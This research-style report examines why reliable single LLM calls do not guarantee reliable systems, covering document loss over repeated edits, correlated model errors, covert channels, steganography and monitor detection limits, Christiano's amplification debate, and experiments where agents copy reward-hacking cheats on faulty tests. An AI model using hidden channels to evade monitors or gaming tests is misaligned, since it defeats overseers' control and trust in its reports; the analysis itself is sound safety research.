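Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, gave 19 models real documents from 52 fields of work, including accounting, music notation and crystallography. Each task had an inverse that would undo it. For example, a model might split a ledger into separate files by category and then, in a new session, merge them back in date order. A perfect model would recover the original, so nobody had to write a reference answer. Each run had ten round trips, or 20 interactions. Software for each field compared the resulting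 document's content with the original, ignoring differences that don't affect the meaning.

The last column shows the score we would expect after 20 interactions if every round trip preserved the same share as the first.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 20 | Expected at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 14.7% | below 0.1% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 48.3% | 41% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 64.1% | 39% |
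| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 72% |

The three best models lost about a quarter of the content on average. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored about the same at first but ended 16 points apart, so a test of one round trip would have been a poor guide to later results. Losses continued but slowed over time, perhaps partly because the tasks repeated and a model can't lose the same content twice. In a longer experiment, GPT-5.4 was down to 58.7% after 100 interactions.

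About 80% of the total loss came from sudden drops of at least ten points in a single round trip, and 55% of GPT-5.4's runs had at least one such drop. Better models had fewer of these drops and had them later. They were also more likely to alter content than to delete it, and a wrong figure may be harder for a user to notice than a missing section.

In other loops, success can fall faster than a constant failure rate would predict. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, had nine older models follow a hidden chain of links, using a tool to reveal each one. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time with eight steps but only 13% with sixteen, where a constant failure rate per step would have given 76%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found one possible reason, which is that models make more mistakes when their own earlier mistakes are in the context.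 Larger models had the same problem, but reasoning before answering reduced it. This effect can't fully explain the document losses, since each edit there began in a new session with only the current files.

A third pattern appears in Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent runs a vending-machine business. According to the survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026), capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that suddenly went wrong and rarely recovered. An error rate measured over a few steps therefore can't reliably predict a long run, and the usual formula, which assumes a constant error rate, can give estimates that are too high or too low.

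### Newer models and checks between rounds

Newer models lose less content. In Laban and colleagues' test, the share that OpenAI's models kept rose from 14.7% to 71.5% in 16 months. The newest of those models dates from March 2026, so current models probably do better. The loss also depends heavily on the material. On Python code, 17 of the 19 models kept at least 98% of the content, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level in only 11 of the 52 fields. Models also lost more from longer documents. GPT-5.4 kept 91% of the content in 1,000-token documents and 60% in 10,000-token documents.

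The four models tested with tools to edit files and run code lost another six points on average. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* calls the benchmark a stress test with little checking between steps, and says that real products can reduce the losses with verification loops. It gives no measurements of such products, but other experiments suggest that checks can work when software enforces them.

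*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a run of more than a million correct steps on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. At each step, the system kept asking for answers until one led by three votes. If each answer is right 99.9% of the time, errors are independent and all wrong answers agree, a wrong answer wins the vote about once in a billion steps. Without voting, a million steps would contain about a thousand errors. The method suits this puzzle because each step has one correct answer. There is no obvious way to count votes when the task is editing a paragraph, because two good edits may not share a sentence.

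It also matters whether software or the agent starts the check. In *PaperAnchor* (2026), an agent revised 24 scientific papers containing planted numerical errors. When software ran a check automatically at each edit, no planted errors remained. When the prompt only gave the agent the option of running the same check, the results were no better than with no check.

A check can also compare the result with the wrong version. Suppose software accepts an edit if it changes protected content by at most 2% from the previous version. Twenty accepted edits can then add up to a 40% change. If the software instead compares each edit with the original, the total change stays within 2% after any number of rounds, so the limit is an invariant. *ConserveEdit* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applies this to images. Its system lets a model redraw only a chosen region, copies everything else from the source,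 and rejects edits that alter protected details too much. When software chose the region, edits confined to it without further checks changed a protected face or text 48% of the time. The full system reduced this to 2%, but it made an acceptable edit in only 53% of cases, mainly because the software often chose the wrong region.

The same approach works for text if most of the document should stay as it is. *PatchWrite* (2026) describes a system that changes a few lines at a time and keeps a change only if the document still compiles and passes a check against the evidence. The system preserved the rest of the document in all 192 test jobs. But when a language model proposed the changes, about 15% of the accepted ones did not fully fix the fault.

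Many of Laban and colleagues' tasks rearrange the entire document, so no part of it stays fixed, but some still have quantities that an edit should preserve. For example, after a model splits a ledger by category, software can check that every transaction appears exactly once and that the total matches the original. If the software rejects every edit that fails this check, repeated edits can't lose a payment or change the total, although a payment may still end up in the wrong category.

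## Information that passes between calls assumed to be independent

In a closed loop, designers intend each output to reach the next call, but in other systems they assume that calls are independent, and the safety argument may depend on that assumption. To hide a theft over ten calls, for example, an accounting model would need information at each call about which records it had already changed. A stateless model that handles every invoice in a fresh context doesn't have this information, so it can't carry out a plan whose later steps depend on earlier ones.

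Calls to the same model share its parameters, so even when they are kept separate they can all follow one rule without exchanging anything, much as two people can meet at a place they agreed on beforehand. Keeping calls separate only prevents one call from responding to what happened in another, and only if nothing carries that information between them.

### What can carry information

The most obvious way for information to pass between calls is as text, such as a chatbot's conversation history or a report that one agent sends to another. *Stateless Yet Not Forgetful* (Salem, Paverd and Abdelnabi, 2026) showed that a language model can carry state across seemingly independent calls through its outputs, when they are fed back to it as input.

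Stored notes and files can carry information between calls over longer periods. An assistant may save a user's preferences and read them weeks later in an unrelated conversation. *Hidden in Memory* examines attacks in which a document or web page causes an assistant to save a false memory about its user. The memory can go unused at first and then influence several later conversations.

An agent's effects on the world can also carry information from one call to another. If an agent changes a price today, tomorrow's sales figures will reflect the change, and a later call may read those figures even if the agent's memory has been deleted.

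The least visible carrier of information between calls is the cache of internal values. While a model processes text, it computes lists of numbers for each token, and software stores them to avoid recomputing them for every new token. According to the survey *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026), these values typically disappear once generation ends. A service can also keep them and reuse them when a later request begins with the same text. Such reuse gives the model no new information, because recomputing the values from that text would give the same result. But if software removes some text from the context and keeps values that the model computed while the text was still there, the removed text can still affect the model's output.

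### A cache that outlasts its text

Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MEMENTO*, measured how much information such cached values retain. Their method saves memory during long reasoning. The model works in blocks and writes a short summary after each one. Software then masks the block, so later tokens can access only the summaries and the current block. But the software keeps the summary's cached values, which the model computed while it could still read the block.

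To find out what the values contained, Kontonis and colleagues inserted a random five-digit passcode into one block. They trained a probe, a small separate network, to guess the digits from the cached values of the next block's summary. The model had computed these values after the software masked the passcode.

| Cached values of | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| The summary of the block with the passcode | 65.2% | 71.2% |
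| The next block's summary | 26.7% | 23.0% |
| A summary written before the passcode | 10% | 10% |

The figures are the percentage of digits that the probe guessed correctly, and chance is 10%. An accuracy of 26.7% implies that the values carried at least 0.16 of the 3.3 bits in a random digit, or about 0.8 bits of the whole passcode. A better probe might recover more. In a small model that Kontonis and colleagues trained on artificial data, the signal weakened with distance but was still present seven blocks later. The signal was equally strong throughout training, which suggests that it comes from the architecture rather than from training.

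Software can close this channel by discarding the cache and recomputing it from the summaries alone. But when Kontonis and colleagues did this, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems fell from 66.1% to 50.8%, so a developer would have a reason to leave the channel open.

All of this happened within a single generation, so it isn't evidence that current services leak information between separate requests. But designs that keep cached values from one call to the next could leak information this way, because deleting a text doesn't delete everything the model computed from it.

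### The confinement problem

Computer scientists studied this kind of leak long before language models. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer can run someone else's program on confidential data without letting the program pass the data to its owner. Lampson first requires the program to be "memoryless", meaning it can't keep information within itself from one call to another. Otherwise it could store the customer's data and pass it to the owner the next time the owner called it.

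A stateless model meets this condition, but Lampson lists several other ways for data to escape. The program could write to a file, send a message, or encode data in the bill, since the program's owner gets a copy. It could also vary how heavily it uses the machine, which another program could detect from the machine's speed. Lampson calls this last kind of route a covert channel because nobody intended it for communication.

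Language model services have similar channels. Many charge by the token, so the bill reveals how long the answers were. If a service responds faster when the start of a prompt is already in its cache, a fast response can reveal that someone recently sent the same text.

Forbidding a program to call any other program would confine it, but Lampson considers this impractical. He instead proposes confining any untrusted program it calls. For an agent, this means a stateless model with access to an untrusted tool is safe only if the tool is also stateless, or at least can't pass on what it stores. The customer must also determine what goes into bills and covert channels. For example, a published formula could fix the bill in advance, and the operating system could slow the program down so that its use of the machine follows a set pattern.

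Lampson acknowledges that there is probably no rigorous way to find every channel in even a moderately complex system, and that closing the covert ones may take a lot of resources. If the customer can accept some leakage, limiting how much information the channels can carry takes fewer resources.

### How much information k calls can carry

Suppose each call returns one of at most 2^b possible outputs, which is to say that an output has b bits. After k calls there are at most 2^(kb) possible series of outputs, so

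information carried by k calls ≤ k × b bits

If the secret is one of S equally likely possibilities, someone who has all the outputs can guess it correctly with probability at most 2^(kb)/S. Each series of outputs leads to one best guess, so at most 2^(kb) of the S possibilities can be guessed correctly. The bound holds for every encoding method, even if each output depends on the earlier ones.

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit (b = 1), so transmitting a 128-bit encryption key takes at least 128 calls. After 100 calls, the chance of naming the key correctly is at most one in 268 million. A page of text has about 700 tokens. If the model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 100,000, a token carries up to 16.6 bits and a page up to about 11,600. Eight tokens are therefore enough to transmit one key, and a page could hold 90.

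The calculation has to include everything the receiver can observe. If a yes-or-no call can also time out, it has three possible results and carries up to 1.58 bits, so the limit for 100 calls rises from 100 bits to 158. If the receiver can also distinguish eight response times, each answer can carry up to three more bits.

A designer can also lower the limit on how much information the calls carry. Suppose a model approves or rejects payments, and the system stops for human review at the first rejection. A hundred calls then have only 101 possible histories, one with no rejection and one for each call at which the first rejection could occur. The calls together therefore carry at most 6.7 bits instead of 100.

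The bound limits the amount of information but not its importance. A plan that depends on a single fact, such as whether anyone is checking the results, needs only one bit to pass between calls. For long text outputs, the bound is usually too high to rule anything out.

### Secure systems that leak once connected

Noninterference is a stricter requirement that secret inputs have no effect on public outputs. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996) gives Goguen and Meseguer's original definition, which covers systems whose inputs fully determine their outputs. Such a system satisfies noninterference if deleting all the secret inputs never changes the public outputs. The agent that invites Dan to lunch only if a private file mentions him would fail, because it would not invite him without the file.

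Many systems also make random choices or depend on timing. For these, a weaker property called deducibility security requires that no public output ever rules out any series of secret inputs. In *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, McCullough (1988) examined whether such properties still hold when two systems are connected. Brackin and colleagues, who include McCullough, describe a counterexample.

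System A receives and sends secret messages for a while. It then sends the public message "stop" and announces whether the total number of secret messages it received and sent was odd or even. Because A can send any number of messages itself, the announcement doesn't rule out any number of secret inputs. System B works the same way, except that it receives "stop" instead of sending it, and each system is secure on its own.

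The two systems can be connected so that each sends its secret messages to the other and A sends its "stop" to B. If they exchange three messages and receive none from outside, both announce "odd". If someone outside also sends one secret message to A, A's total is four and B's is three, so A announces "even" and B announces "odd". Each message between the systems adds one to both totals, so the announcements differ only if outsiders have sent an odd number of secret messages. As with the two shares of a secret in the earlier example, an observer learns nothing from either announcement alone but learns one bit from both together.

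McCullough proposed a stronger property called restrictiveness, which divides the system's internal state into a public and a secret part. Secret inputs must leave the public part unchanged. From any two states with the same public part, the system must respond to public inputs in the same way, be able to produce the same public outputs, and end up in states whose public parts still match. System B fails this test because a secret message that arrives just before "stop" changes B's announcement, and B has no time to send another message that would hide the change.

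*A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) states that restrictive systems remain restrictive when connected. Brackin and colleagues prove this by applying the rules to each system separately and showing that the messages between them preserve the match between public parts. Restrictiveness is the same as noninterference for the deterministic systems that Goguen and Meseguer considered, so the problem with connecting systems doesn't arise for them.

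Zakinthinos and Lee (1995), in *The composability of non-interference*, proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference is preserved when systems are connected without feedback. They also gave a way to preserve it when there is feedback. In the counterexample, the feedback consists of B's messages to A. If B sent them elsewhere, they would count only towards B's total and would again hide how many messages had arrived from outside.

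These properties are hard to apply to language models. Agents that answer each other create feedback, and their outputs are random. Deducibility security and restrictiveness also concern what is possible, not how likely it is. A model that revealed a password 99% of the time and a random string otherwise could satisfy deducibility security, because no output would rule out any password with certainty. No one can reliably divide a model's internal state into public and secret parts either, so in practice the software around the model has to keep secrets out of calls that produce public outputs, as systems that track data flow try to do.

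### Hidden messages as a statistical problem

If a channel has to stay open, a monitor can still look for hidden messages in it. Steganography is hiding a message in innocent-looking material. In the standard model, two prisoners exchange letters that a warden reads. The warden only has to decide whether there is a hidden message, not decode it.

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, measures the security of a hiding scheme by the statistical distance between ordinary and altered messages. Let P(x) be the probability of message x when nothing is hidden, and Q(x) its probability when the sender uses the scheme. The distance, known as relative entropy, is

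D = sum over all x of P(x) × log₂(P(x)/Q(x))

D is zero only if the two distributions are identical, in which case the warden can do no better than guess. If the warden never accuses an innocent sender, the probability of missing a hidden message is at least 2^(−D).

For D = 0.01, the warden misses at least 99.3% of altered messages when judging each one alone. But distances add up over independent messages, so a thousand messages have a total distance of 10, and the lower limit on missed detections falls to about 0.1%. Small differences reveal a watermark over many answers in the same way. Cachin also shows that for any fixed rate of false accusations, the best test's chance of missing the scheme eventually shrinks exponentially with the number of messages.

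This assumes the warden has an accurate model of ordinary messages. Cachin warns that the theory is only as good as that model. For example, an encrypted message is perfectly hidden among random bits, but no warden would let prisoners exchange random bits.

### Why more messages make detection easier

*Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010) describes the square-root law, under which the amount of information a sender can hide safely grows only with the square root of the amount of material available. This happens because the traces of an imperfect scheme add up faster than chance variation does.

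Suppose ordinary material consists of random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. A scheme alters 1% of them, and an altered bit is 1 with probability 60%. The warden counts the ones.

| Bits observed | Bits altered | Expected surplus of ones | Typical chance variation | Surplus relative to variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 50 | 0.2 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 2 |
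| 100 million | 1 million | 100,000 | 5,000 | 20 |

The scheme alters the same share of bits in every sample, but the surplus is invisible in the smallest sample and obvious in the largest. To stay as hidden as in the first row, the scheme could alter only ten times as many bits each time the material grew a hundredfold.

A monitor that judges each output alone misses evidence spread across outputs. In *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis*, Ker studied how to combine weak evidence from many objects, and found that the amount of data that can be hidden without detection grows only as the square root of the number of objects. But in 2010 he still listed finding good ways to combine the evidence as an open problem. The monitor must also work out which outputs belong together, which is as difficult here as it is for decomposed tasks.

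The square root law doesn't apply to perfect schemes, in which altered and ordinary messages have exactly the same distribution. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009) argues that nobody is likely to build a perfect scheme for complex material such as digital media, because nobody knows exactly how the ordinary material varies. This argument is less reassuring for language models, because they compute the probability of every token they produce. Undetectable watermarks show that generated text can contain a pattern that no feasible test will find without the key. Pooling evidence can expose poorly designed schemes, but only limiting how much information the messages can carry works against all schemes.

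### Learners that come to influence their later inputs

Whether a model uses any of these channels depends partly on its training. Developers can try to discourage plans that span several calls by rewarding each output only for its immediate result, but Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that this doesn't always work.

In one of their tests, a learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its present choice and its previous one:

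| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point immediately but loses a full point at the next step. A learner that maximizes only its present reward should therefore defect. The learners in this test had no memory and received no information about their previous choice. Each consisted of a single number, the probability of defecting.

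Simple learners trained on the immediate reward almost always learned to defect, as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often came to cooperate. The reward was unchanged, but the replacement step favours cooperators because a learner that always cooperates earns 0 per step, while one that always defects earns −½.

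This happened even when selection was based on only one step, because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated just before and is already receiving the benefit. A similar correlation affected Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action. In three of five runs without selection between learners, Q-learning cooperated 80% to 90% of the time.

A developer could add such a selection step without noticing. If a company trains a chatbot on the quality of individual answers but keeps whichever version brings the most users back, it also selects for answers that influence later conversations.

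Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that another learner inherits the results of its choice. If half the learners cooperate and half defect, each has an even chance of following a cooperator, so cooperators earn −½ on average and defectors 0, and selection again favours defecting. Context swapping reduced cooperation almost to the level seen without selection, except that small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

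Context swapping was not effective in a simulation of news recommendation, where showing an article increased a user's interest in similar ones and could cause other users to leave. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, but it also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster. At equal accuracy, the extra change appeared only in recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, so testing a weaker recommender would not have revealed it.

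## Chains and teams of individually well-behaved calls

Developers often combine many calls to build a system that is more reliable or more capable than a single call. Whether the good behaviour of each call carries over to the system depends first on how the calls are combined.

If a task has twenty steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time and one error ruins the result, the whole chain succeeds 0.99^20 of the time, or 82%, if errors are independent. Voting has the opposite effect. Suppose three calls answer the same yes-or-no question and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

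3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

If the three calls always err together, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time.

A designer can also take a majority vote at every step of a chain. If each call has an independent 1% chance of error, using three calls per step raises the twenty-step success rate from 82% to 99.4%. But if a tenth of each call's errors are shared by all three calls, the success rate is 97.5%, so the chain fails about four times as often as with independent errors.

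The voting system in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* has a similar weakness. If a call gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong one, the right answer wins a vote that requires a lead of k with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

For p = 90% and k = 3, the right answer has a 99.9% chance of winning the vote. On a hard step where p is 40%, that chance is 23%, and requiring a lead of ten lowers it to less than 2%. Voting makes the model's most likely answer even more likely to be chosen, whether or not it is right. The million-step run therefore depended on the right answer being the most likely one at every step. The system also discarded answers with warning signs such as a faulty format, partly to reduce errors that several calls might share.

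### How often models make the same mistakes

Calls to one model share its blind spots, so developers often use several different models instead. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models in pairs on a test with three wrong options per question. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. For 349 models on a second test, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the overlap among accurate models, because a wrong key marks them all wrong for giving the same correct answer.

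Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, translated such correlations into a number of votes. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

independent judges. Nine models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.39 when they judged how pairs of sentences relate, so they were worth 2.2 votes. Under this formula, no number of similar judges would be worth more than 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many sentences about which people disagree, however, and counted the majority human view as correct, so some of these shared errors may have been reasonable readings.

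Choosing models from different families reduces the correlation but may hardly reduce the number of shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, consider two models that check whether claims are true. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, with error correlation ρ, both accept the same false claim with probability

p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

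If two models each have an error rate of 10%, both err together 1% of the time when their errors are independent, 4.2% when the correlation is 0.36, and 3.3% when it is 0.26. Gorbett and colleagues found average correlations of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them when they estimated each model's verdict from its internal values. The rate of shared errors was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another estimation method, pairs from different families shared slightly more errors than pairs from the same family (8.9% against 8.4%), although their correlation was again lower. The accuracy of the two models can therefore matter more than whether they belong to the same family.

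Checking for contradictions can detect some shared errors without an answer key. If two models both accept "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", they must share an error. But if both accept only the false claim, the check misses the error because their answers are consistent.

Pairwise correlations also don't determine how often a larger group fails together. Suppose three calls each err half the time, and every pair is independent. If the number of errors is always even (zero or two), the three never fail together, but the majority is wrong 75% of the time. If the number is always odd (one or three), all three fail together 25% of the time, and the majority is wrong only then. A developer who measured only pairs would get identical results in both cases.

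Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models in the study, from 21 providers, failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). A standard statistical model based on correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Neither voting among these models nor choosing between them can solve a problem that they all get wrong.

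Developers can still do better by choosing models that differ from one another. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimated how differently models write by testing how well a compression program could compress their answers together. Groups of five models selected for diversity gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups. This gain is useful but far smaller than the gain from models whose errors were independent.

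### Building a stronger system from weaker calls

Chen's ceiling applies only to systems that return one of the answers they receive. A system that splits a question into parts can produce an answer that no single call would have given. Between 2016 and 2018, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed using this to build powerful AI that remains aligned, meaning that it tries to do what its overseers want. The process has three steps:

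1. A person answers hard questions by dividing them among many copies of a weak but aligned model. This is amplification.
2. Developers train a new model to imitate the whole group at a lower cost. This is distillation.
3. The person repeats the process with copies of the new model.

Christiano used the term capability amplification for the aim of making the group more capable than its members. He hoped that repeated rounds could take a trivial starting model to almost any desired level of ability. Reliability amplification was meant to make random failures rarer, and security amplification was meant to make it harder to find inputs that cause a failure.

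Suppose an answer requires 1,000 calls, each with an independent one-in-10,000 chance of failing in a way that corrupts the whole answer. The answer will be corrupted 9.5% of the time. Replacing each call with a majority vote of three calls reduces this to about 0.003%. But this works only if failure is unlikely on every input. If most calls fail on some input, voting makes failure on that input even more likely, so reliability amplification can't replace security amplification.

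In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher, objected that alignment doesn't generally carry over from parts to a whole. If many good people each carry out one tiny step of a computer program that none of them understands, their goodness can't influence what the program does. Yudkowsky argued that an agent's alignment applies only to things the agent understands. He doubted that agents who each work for one day, long enough to learn only algebra, could together invent an advanced method of calculus unless they were blindly running a smarter program. Such a program might also learn to manipulate the agents whose approval it was meant to seek.

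Christiano agreed that aligned parts aren't enough. He argued that misalignment comes from specific optimisation pressures, such as a search for whatever earns approval. If the first agents don't optimise for anything harmful, and each round adds ability without introducing harmful optimisation, the result should stay aligned. Alignment would then be an invariant, in the sense used earlier for the water tank. He conceded that aligned agents could still carry out a misaligned search together, in which case the method would fail.

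They also disagreed about distillation. Yudkowsky accepted that a perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the original, but thought that only an extremely powerful AI could produce one. A less exact imitation might pass every test of its work while doing something harmful that the tests missed. Christiano didn't expect perfect imitation either. He relied on a stronger overseer with access to the new model's reasoning, and on methods for finding the situations in which the model would behave worst. He regarded both as hard unsolved problems.

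*Problems with Amplification/Distillation* objects more narrowly that almost every agent is aligned only under certain conditions. For example, a box-moving robot might be safe only as long as it can't plan more than 16 moves ahead. Each round gives the new model new tasks and powers, so developers need evidence of how it behaves with them, not just evidence that the previous model was aligned.

The two sides therefore assumed different guarantees about a single call. Christiano considered a call good if it did no harmful optimisation, and he hoped that combining calls carefully would preserve this property. Yudkowsky thought that even a well-intentioned call gave no guarantee about consequences it couldn't understand. Christiano thought the underlying disagreement was about whether difficult thinking can be divided into small pieces, and he hoped to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

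### Cheating that spreads between agents

Three experiments from late 2026 tested the simpler assumption that models which behave well alone also behave well around other agents. None of them involved training new models on a team's work, so they don't settle the debate about amplification.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, four-fifths of which used a single model, GPT-5.6-luna. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade writing code specifically to pass that test. Honest agents could either submit correct code that failed it or report the fault.

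When working alone, 7% of these agents cheated. In teams, they could read their teammates' code and see whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. At the 7% rate, a team of sixteen would have about one cheater on average. If the system accepted that agent's cheat and the other fifteen agents saw it, about fourteen of them would cheat too.

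The record of other agents' work explains only part of the difference between lone agents and teams. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team agents cheated. Their instructions included a sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave this sentence to lone agents, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, only 4 of 68 team agents did. The "accepted" label seems to act as permission, but the record also shows agents a working way to cheat. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected almost every cheat, 34% of the agents who then saw one cheated.

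Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to read the unlabelled work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but only to 12% if honest agents posted warnings. After a warning, 82% of agents still cheated if the system had accepted the cheat, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label.

It is uncertain how far these results apply elsewhere. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. On a second problem in the networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results don't show how often such a chain would start in ordinary work.

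### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Agents can also make a team less safe without breaking any rule. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of a manager and eight programmers, all using the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for software that caught at least 95% of cases and kept the average cost at $1,000 or less per patient. The agents could not meet both goals, so they had to choose between them.

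With Claude Mythos Preview, the sepsis detection rate of the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and five or less for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. The gap on this task was 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 for the other models, so a model's gap on one task did not reliably predict its gap on the other.

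The table shows how many points each arrangement gained over the basic team, averaged across the five models. The safety score is the share of sepsis cases caught in the first task and the share of recommended articles free of misinformation in the second.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | Recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
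| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The safety lead was one programmer with responsibility for the whole system and permission to change any file. The manager wrote the safety document before dividing up the work. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety didn't reliably close the gap on the sepsis task. Neither did making them report concerns to the manager or review one another's work, even when the reviews focused on safety.

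Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent leaves a problem for someone else. Team members less often ran the finished sepsis software on real data, and less often tried to fix the failures they saw. Differences in testing the software and in finding and fixing problems statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but only 16% on the recommender task. Even the 84% figure doesn't prove that these behaviours caused the gap, because the researchers observed them rather than assigning them.

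The scores also depend on treating the single agent's choice as the right one. Software that sent every patient for treatment would catch all sepsis cases at four times the target cost, so a lower score partly reflects more concern for the budget. Favouring safety is reasonable when a missed case is fatal, but the experiment gives less guidance where the right balance between safety and cost is unclear.

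### One agent for each user

In the teams above, all agents worked on the same task. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied teams whose agents each served a different user but shared a resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. These agents could message one another. The study compared the teams with a coordinator, a single agent that received every user's request. The table's first two rows give the value of completed work as a share of the best possible value. The clinic rows give the share of urgent patients whom the agents booked in time while rebooking any patient this displaced.

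| Setting | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for merging code | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, facts arrive in one call | 83% | 71% | 89% | 85% |
| Clinic, facts arrive over several calls | 85% | 70% | 60% | 45% |

In a fourth setting, where assistants arranged group meals and trips, the coordinator fulfilled a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

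The causes differed between settings. With the computing budget, many agents in large teams did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In the group bookings, the agent that completed the order was nearly always sent a message with the user's request, but in only 47% to 67% of cases did it have that message in its context when it placed the order.

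Different failures also needed different remedies. Adding a team lead helped with the computing budget, but letting only a lead complete group orders did no better than running the failed cases again. Software that blocked an order until the agent had read its messages worked better, fixing 73% of Opus 5's failed cases, compared with 46% for a rerun. In the clinic, better instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%, although the coordinator didn't receive those instructions. A team can therefore do well without a single agent in charge if its designers know which failure to prevent.

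Paliskara and colleagues designed the scenarios to make users' requests conflict, so the gaps may be smaller where resources are plentiful. They measured how well the group did overall, which doesn't show whether any agent behaved badly. A coordinator also isn't always possible, because it needs access to everyone's requests, and competing companies or strangers with private medical needs may not want to share one agent.

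## Testing and certifying whole sequences of calls

The team experiments scored the finished work of the whole group, because scoring each agent separately would have missed many of the failures. Anyone testing an AI system also has to decide what counts as one trial, and the same results can look reassuring or alarming depending on that choice.

### What counts as one trial

Suppose a service has 10,000 accounts, each with ten conversations of ten calls, and 100 of the million answers are harmful. The rate of harmful answers per call is 0.01%. If the 100 answers went to 100 different accounts, 1% of accounts received one. If they all went to the same account, only 0.01% of accounts received any, but its user may now have everything needed for a harmful project.

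| Unit | What a test measures | Failures it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Call | How often one answer is harmful | Harm from repeated requests, combined answers or earlier context |
| Conversation | How often a whole conversation turns harmful | Tasks spread over several conversations |
| Account | Whether one account's requests add up to something harmful | Tasks spread over several accounts, and people who share answers |
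| Task | Whether someone reaches a harmful goal, however many calls it takes | Goals that nobody thought to test |
| Deployment | How much harm all use of the service causes over a period | Harm that nobody reports or traces to the service |

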